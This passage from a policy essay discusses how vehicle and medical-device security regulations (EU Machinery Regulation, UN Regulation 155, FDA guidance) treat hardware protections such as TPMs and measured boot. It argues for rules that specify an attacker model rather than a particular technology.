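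From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require machines, including robots, to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect evidence of any intervention in it, legitimate or not. Measured boot would be a natural way to produce such evidence, and the rule is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring it. The machine does not have to send the evidence to anyone, so the rule does not require remote attestation.

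### Should the rules name a technology?

Regulators have good reasons not to require a specific technology such as a TPM. If a rule written ten years ago had required a TPM in every driving computer, a carmaker could have complied by using the AMD firmware TPM that researchers later broke. Vehicles last long enough for a required technology to be broken more than once, and replacing it in law can take years. No single technology would also suit both a car and a disposable glucose sensor.

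A detailed list can also lead manufacturers to check off items instead of thinking about their product. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Summary of Vehicle Cyber Security Workshop* (2022), a workshop of countries that apply the UN vehicle agreements concluded that most of Regulation 155's effect came from its risk assessment, and that Annex 5 should not become a checklist.

These rules let the maker decide how seriously to take an attack. A carmaker cannot formally declare physical attacks out of scope under Regulation 155, but giving them a very low feasibility rating can have nearly the same effect, because the rating justifies weak protection and steers the authority's testing elsewhere. Similarly, the FDA allows medical device makers to transfer a risk to the user if they explain it properly, so a maker could tell hospitals to keep a device in a locked room. That advice is reasonable for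 a scanner but does little to protect a pump that a patient takes home.

Approval under Regulation 155 does not seem to ensure protection against known attacks. Tesla sells cars with its Hardware 4 computer in Europe, where they presumably have this approval, yet Kühnapfel and colleagues broke into the computer in much the same way as Hardware 3. Outsiders can't tell how Tesla rated the attack, because the authorities keep such documents confidential.

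Leaving the choice of hardware to each maker also produces incompatible systems. *New Era of Automotive Cybersecurity* (Mazzara, 2026) describes the industry as fragmented among proprietary solutions and outlines a move towards a standardised, regulated approach. Voluntary codes can fill some of the gap. *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, covers both physical and cyber security risks to vehicle safety, but carmakers are not required to follow it.

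A rule could instead specify the attacker a product must resist and leave the choice of technology to the maker. The FDA already tells device makers to assume that the network is hostile, and TPM certification tests chips against attackers of a given strength. A vehicle rule could tell makers to assume that the attacker owns the car, has a spare computer to practise on and can take six months. The carmaker could then choose a discrete TPM, a hardened main chip or something newer, but it could not lower the rating by assuming that nobody will open the case.

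Such a rule would also push makers to lock out owners, such as patients who run their own dosing software, and investigators who want to read a crashed car's storage. A narrower rule would require only that breaking into one unit does not help an attacker break into other people's, as the FDA recommends for keys. Owners could then alter their own equipment without exposing other people's keys, although cars of the same type would still share the same model weights.
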